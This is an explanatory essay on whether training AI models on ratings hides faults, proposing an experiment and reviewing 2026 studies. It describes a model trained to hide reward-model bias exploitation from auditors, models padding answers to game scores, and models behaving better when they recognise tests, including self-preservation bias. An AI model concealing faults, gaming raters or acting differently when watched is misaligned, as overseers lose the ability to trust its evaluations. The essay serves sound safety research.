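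### When a model does the auditing

The automated audits that Leike relies on combine questioning with regrading. Both the auditor model and the judge model can have blind spots. The judge is also a rater, so if the developer uses its verdicts to decide which version of a model to keep, selection may also favour versions that satisfy the judge.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, show that an audit can fail badly against a model trained to resist it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so.

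An automated auditor questioned the model 100 times at each stage. It easily got the model to reveal its aim before the last stage but almost never afterwards, even when it knew which biases to ask about. The model kept exploiting the biases as much as before. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure this because they had planted the behaviour and could tell a judge model exactly what to look for.

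The concealment came from deliberate training against this kind of questioning, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. Even so, a low rate of admissions is weak evidence of good behaviour if the model could have learned what auditors ask. Looking inside the network may help. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the biases, but they don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

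## A comparison that would tell the two sides apart

All of these methods estimate how much raters miss in one model's work. The two sides disagree about how training changes that amount, and whether the change depends on how much harm the faults could do. The experiment proposed here would measure both. Several teams ran parts of it in 2026, but no published study seems to have run all of it.

### Four groups of tasks, three versions of a model

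Suppose the model has to write a program that calculates amounts from a table of records. The experimenters can change what the amounts are for, and separately change what the raters see.

| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | The amounts set the order of a mailing list, and raters have thorough tests | The amounts set drug doses in a simulated hospital, and raters have thorough tests |
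| Hard to check | The amounts set the order of a mailing list, and raters have five minutes and the model's summary | The amounts set drug doses in a simulated hospital, and raters have five minutes and the model's summary |

The program is equally hard to write in all four groups. This avoids a problem with Greenblatt's observations, where work that was hard to check was usually also long and hard to do.

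If the experimenters keep information from raters, they may face the complaint that Chandna and colleagues made about the missing passages. They should therefore add tasks that are inherently hard to judge, such as specialist questions whose answers are rated by lay people. They also need a ground truth for every task and a harm score for each kind of fault, fixed before anyone sees the model's work. They should keep some tasks out of all training and use them only for testing.

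The experimenters then compare three versions of one model:

- the *starting model*, before this training
- the *ratings-trained model*, a copy trained on ordinary ratings
- the *truth-trained model*, another copy given the same tasks and the same number of attempts and updates, but scored on ground truth.

The added harm from training a model to avoid what looks bad is the harm left by the ratings-trained model minus the harm left by the truth-trained one. The truth-trained model is a fairer baseline than zero harm, because some faults come from lack of ability and no reward would have removed them. But it may have learned to avoid only the faults that the ground truth records, so the test should include some kinds of task that neither model was trained on.

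Saving both copies at several points in training shows the effect of stronger optimisation, and repeating the experiment with small, medium and large models shows the effect of capability. Raters should first spend equal time on every task, to isolate the effect of harm on the model. In a second round, they should spend longer on the high-harm tasks, which is closer to what a careful customer would do in ordinary life.

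### The ratio of falls

The same raters grade the test answers of all three versions. Ground truth then divides the faults into those that the raters caught and those that they missed, and the experimenters calculate

ratio of falls = (percentage fall in missed faults) / (percentage fall in caught faults)

Suppose training on ratings cuts caught faults from 80 to 8 per 1,000 tasks in one group, and missed faults from 20 to 12. Caught faults have fallen by 90% and missed faults by 40%, so the ratio of the fall in missed faults to the fall in caught faults is 40%/90%, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 means that missed faults fell by the same percentage as caught faults, 0 means that they did not fall, and a negative ratio means that they rose, which is displacement.

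The fall in missed faults is g from earlier sections. Dividing g by the fall in caught faults adjusts for how well the training worked in the first place. A 40% fall in missed faults is disappointing if caught faults fell by 90%, but it is the most optimists could expect if caught faults also fell by 40%.

Now suppose the truth-trained model still has 10 faults per 1,000 tasks, of which raters catch 6 and miss 4. The ratings-trained model has 20, so training it to avoid what looks bad leaves 10 more faults, 8 of which raters miss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a related correction. It takes the gap between a model's score and its true quality after training and subtracts the gap that existed before, which separates what training added from what was already wrong.

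The ratio can mislead in two ways. If caught faults fall only from 80 to 78 and missed faults from 20 to 19, the ratio is 2, but both counts have barely changed. And a fall from 20 missed faults to 12 could mean that training removed eight and hid no new ones, or that it removed 14 and taught the model to hide six that raters used to see. To tell these last two cases apart, the experimenters have to record the kind of each fault.

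### Predictions to write down first

Both sides would need to commit to thresholds before the first run. Those below are suggestions that nobody has endorsed. Cost is measured as a share of each group's original harm, because otherwise the high-harm groups would have higher costs simply because each fault counts for more.

| Measurement | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of falls, easy-to-check groups | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
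| Ratio of falls, hard-to-check groups | 0.8 or more | 0.2 or less, perhaps negative |
| Cost in hard-to-check work, high harm against low harm | About the same | Larger with high harm |
| Cost as optimisation gets stronger | Flat or shrinking | Growing |
| Cost as models get more capable | Flat or shrinking | Growing |

The invented ratio of 0.44 falls between the thresholds, so it would not settle the dispute. Neither would a result in which the truth-trained model did no better than the ratings-trained one on the hard-to-check group because the task was too hard for the model under any reward. Missed faults might also fall early in training and rise later. Optimists would then be right about developers who stop early and pessimists about those who don't, and the two sides would have to argue about how hard developers train in practice. If the ratio was low only when raters had five minutes,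 that would be a reason to give raters more time, but it would be little evidence about work that nobody can judge.

### What teams have already measured

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison of ratings with truth. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. Ten features of the situation could matter, such as the user's role, and a program could work out exactly which ones did. The true score rewarded explanations for naming those features and no others.

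The starting model scored 0.731. The team trained copies of it for 150 steps, some on the true score and others on flawed versions of that score. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| What the training score checked | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right features (ground truth) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The same, as read by a judge model | 0.865 |
| The same, but with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
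| Only whether the model said "allow" or "block" correctly | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last score never penalised unnecessary features, so the model padded its lists. One explanation named eight features when only three had determined the outcome. On average, the model did 0.218 worse with this score than when trained on the truth, and ended up worse than it had started. The judge model did no measurable damage in its single run. Each side can therefore point to a rater in these results that fits its view.

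A developer should also record whether the model was still learning during training. In the run where the score checked only one word, nearly every answer earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. A low ratio of falls in such a run would mainly reflect stalled training.

When the team repeated the work with different software and models, the padding flaw did damage in all ten comparisons, and clearly more than chance in seven. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. Even the two truth-trained runs in the table differ by 0.067. Anyone running the full experiment would need several runs, and preferably more than one implementation, before treating a ratio as general.

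*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the strength of optimisation. The team trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a rater model that ticked off items on a checklist. They used three leading models that played no part in training as a stand-in for ground truth. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the items the rater had just begun to credit were rejected by all three reference models.

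With a weak rater, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science ones. With a strong rater, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A rising share doesn't by itself prove more false credit, but the weak rater's medical model also got worse on a separate test, losing a quarter of its earlier gain by the end. The pessimists' prediction about optimisation held for the weak rater but not the strong one.

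The mix of mistakes that the rater let through, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, hardly changed during training, which favours the optimists. The mistakes became more numerous but didn't shift to new kinds that would be harder to find. The choice of ground truth also matters. Even with the strong rater, judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A ground truth that used the raters' own checklist would have missed this disagreement.

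The evidence on capability is mixed. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replications, extra preliminary training raised a model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the loss from the padding flaw rose from 0.017 to 0.087, as pessimists would expect. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues saw nearly the same rise in false credit, about 25 points, in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge instead of the model being trained, and accuracy began to decline sooner with a weaker judge.

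*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't, in general, skip the ground truth and rely on warning signs in the training records, because training leaves the same records whether the answers that the rater accepts are right or wrong. In the paper's demonstration, a small language model had to replace digits by a rule, and the rater checked only the last two digits. The rater ended up accepting 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the team also checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the verdicts to correct the training, 95.2% of all answers were correct.

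The experiment's design partly caused that collapse. Each prompt included a wrong answer with the right ending, and 30% of the examples in the model's preliminary training copied that trick. In a simpler simulation, the result depended on how common the trick was at the start. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong, training made the learner more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same raters can therefore look harmless or disastrous depending on the starting model, which is another reason to measure that model.

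*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for giving a rater known biases and observing how they affect training. Experimenters can adapt this approach to choose their raters' blind spots.

None of these studies compares low-harm work with high-harm work, so there is no direct evidence on the prediction where the two sides differ most. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest, because they weight checklist items by importance, but leaving an important point out of an answer isn't the same as hurting someone.

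### How many trials rare failures need

Even the ratio of falls needs more data than the round numbers suggest. With 1,000 tasks in a group, chance alone makes a change from 20 missed faults to 12 compatible with anything from a 71% fall to a 23% rise, so the ratio could lie anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.79. With 10,000 tasks and the same rates, the range shrinks to roughly 0.28 to 0.58. (Both ranges ignore the smaller uncertainty about caught faults.)

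Very harmful failures may be so rare that the experimenters see none. If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean run bounds the failure rate at

p < 3/n, with 95% confidence

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the experimenters would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

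Rates that low can still matter, since a few very harmful failures can outweigh many minor ones, as in the earlier examples.

The requirement of 30,000 clean trials assumes that the ground-truth check catches every failure. If it catches only half, the requirement doubles to 60,000. If an expert needs half an hour per verdict, 30,000 verdicts take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. The trials must also be independent, which 30,000 rewordings of one prompt would not be.

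If a failure can happen only in certain situations, experimenters can measure its rate with fewer tests by testing only those situations. Suppose a model can disable a safety check in only one task in 100. If it passes 300 tests that all offer the opportunity, its failure rate in such situations is below 1%, and its overall rate is below 1 in 10,000. This works only if the experimenters know which situations offer the opportunity and how often they come up, which they don't know for failures that nobody has imagined.

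### Tests that models recognise

No one will let an experimental model set real patients' doses, so the high-harm groups have to be simulated. A model that recognizes the simulation may behave better than it would in real use. By 2026 this was a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

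If all three versions recognised the test equally often and their behaviour improved equally as a result, much of the comparison would still be valid. The greater danger is that training itself makes models better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows some sign of this. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training. Several were related to fake or suspicious content, and suppressing such a pattern made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. In a before-and-after comparison of a model like that, the apparent improvement from training would depend partly on the test looking like a test.

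Telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all the models that *Value Leakage* (2026) tested. Before being told, most had shown little sign of suspecting a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening one model's awareness of tests lowered its rate of self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing that awareness left the rate almost unchanged, but the model had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there may have been little to suppress. In a second model, both strengthening and suppressing awareness lowered the bias, which suggests that the intervention also affected something else.

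Other results point to small effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of reasoning models with publicly available weights. But it also cites earlier work by Schoen and colleagues in which the same kind of change did affect how often models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the behaviour in depth in just one model. The effect seems real for some models and some kinds of behaviour, and experimenters have no standard correction to subtract.

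One weakness of the proposed design is that the model's behaviour may depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that one model, Qwen3-32B, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it remarked in its reasoning that a prompt was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it remarked that the prompt was testing its limits. A simulated hospital probably looks more like a safety test than a mailing list does. The model might therefore behave better than usual in exactly the groups where pessimists expect the worst behaviour, and the results would favour the optimists for the wrong reason.

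Experimenters can at least measure how well models recognize tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts how often a model mentions tests without prompting, and separately asks it to tell test records from real ones. Applying both measures to all three versions, in every group, would show whether recognition differs in ways that could distort the comparison. Having the models pick up real work sessions partway through, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, would make the low-harm tasks more convincing, but few companies have many records of real high-harm work.

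A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that was trained not to mention tests in its reasoning but could still infer from a prompt that it was being tested, nearly as well as before the training. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that no finite set of behavioural tests can separate a model that reacts to signs of testing from one that doesn't. A good result in the high-harm groups would therefore persuade optimists more than pessimists, but a bad result would be harder to dismiss, since recognising a test gives a model reason to look good.

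### Where the ground truth gives out

The experiment needs tasks that raters judge inaccurately but someone else can judge accurately, and such tasks may not be typical. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike guesses that his team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks because the ones with known answers may not be the ones where reasoning helps.

More capable models narrow the selection of tasks. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they will produce more elaborate work that people find harder to evaluate. A task could then be easy to check when a small model does it but hard to check when a large one does, so the experimenters would have to measure the raters' accuracy for each model instead of sorting the tasks into easy and hard groups once.

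When a question is too hard for experts to judge reliably, their verdict is just another rating. The truth-trained model would then learn to satisfy the experts, the ratings-trained model would learn to satisfy the raters, and both could end up with the same hidden faults. The measured harm from training a model to avoid what looks bad would shrink towards zero, as the optimists predict, but only because the experimenters could no longer detect it. Formal proofs and forecasts avoid this problem, because a computer can check a proof and later events show whether a forecast was right, but the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues do not.
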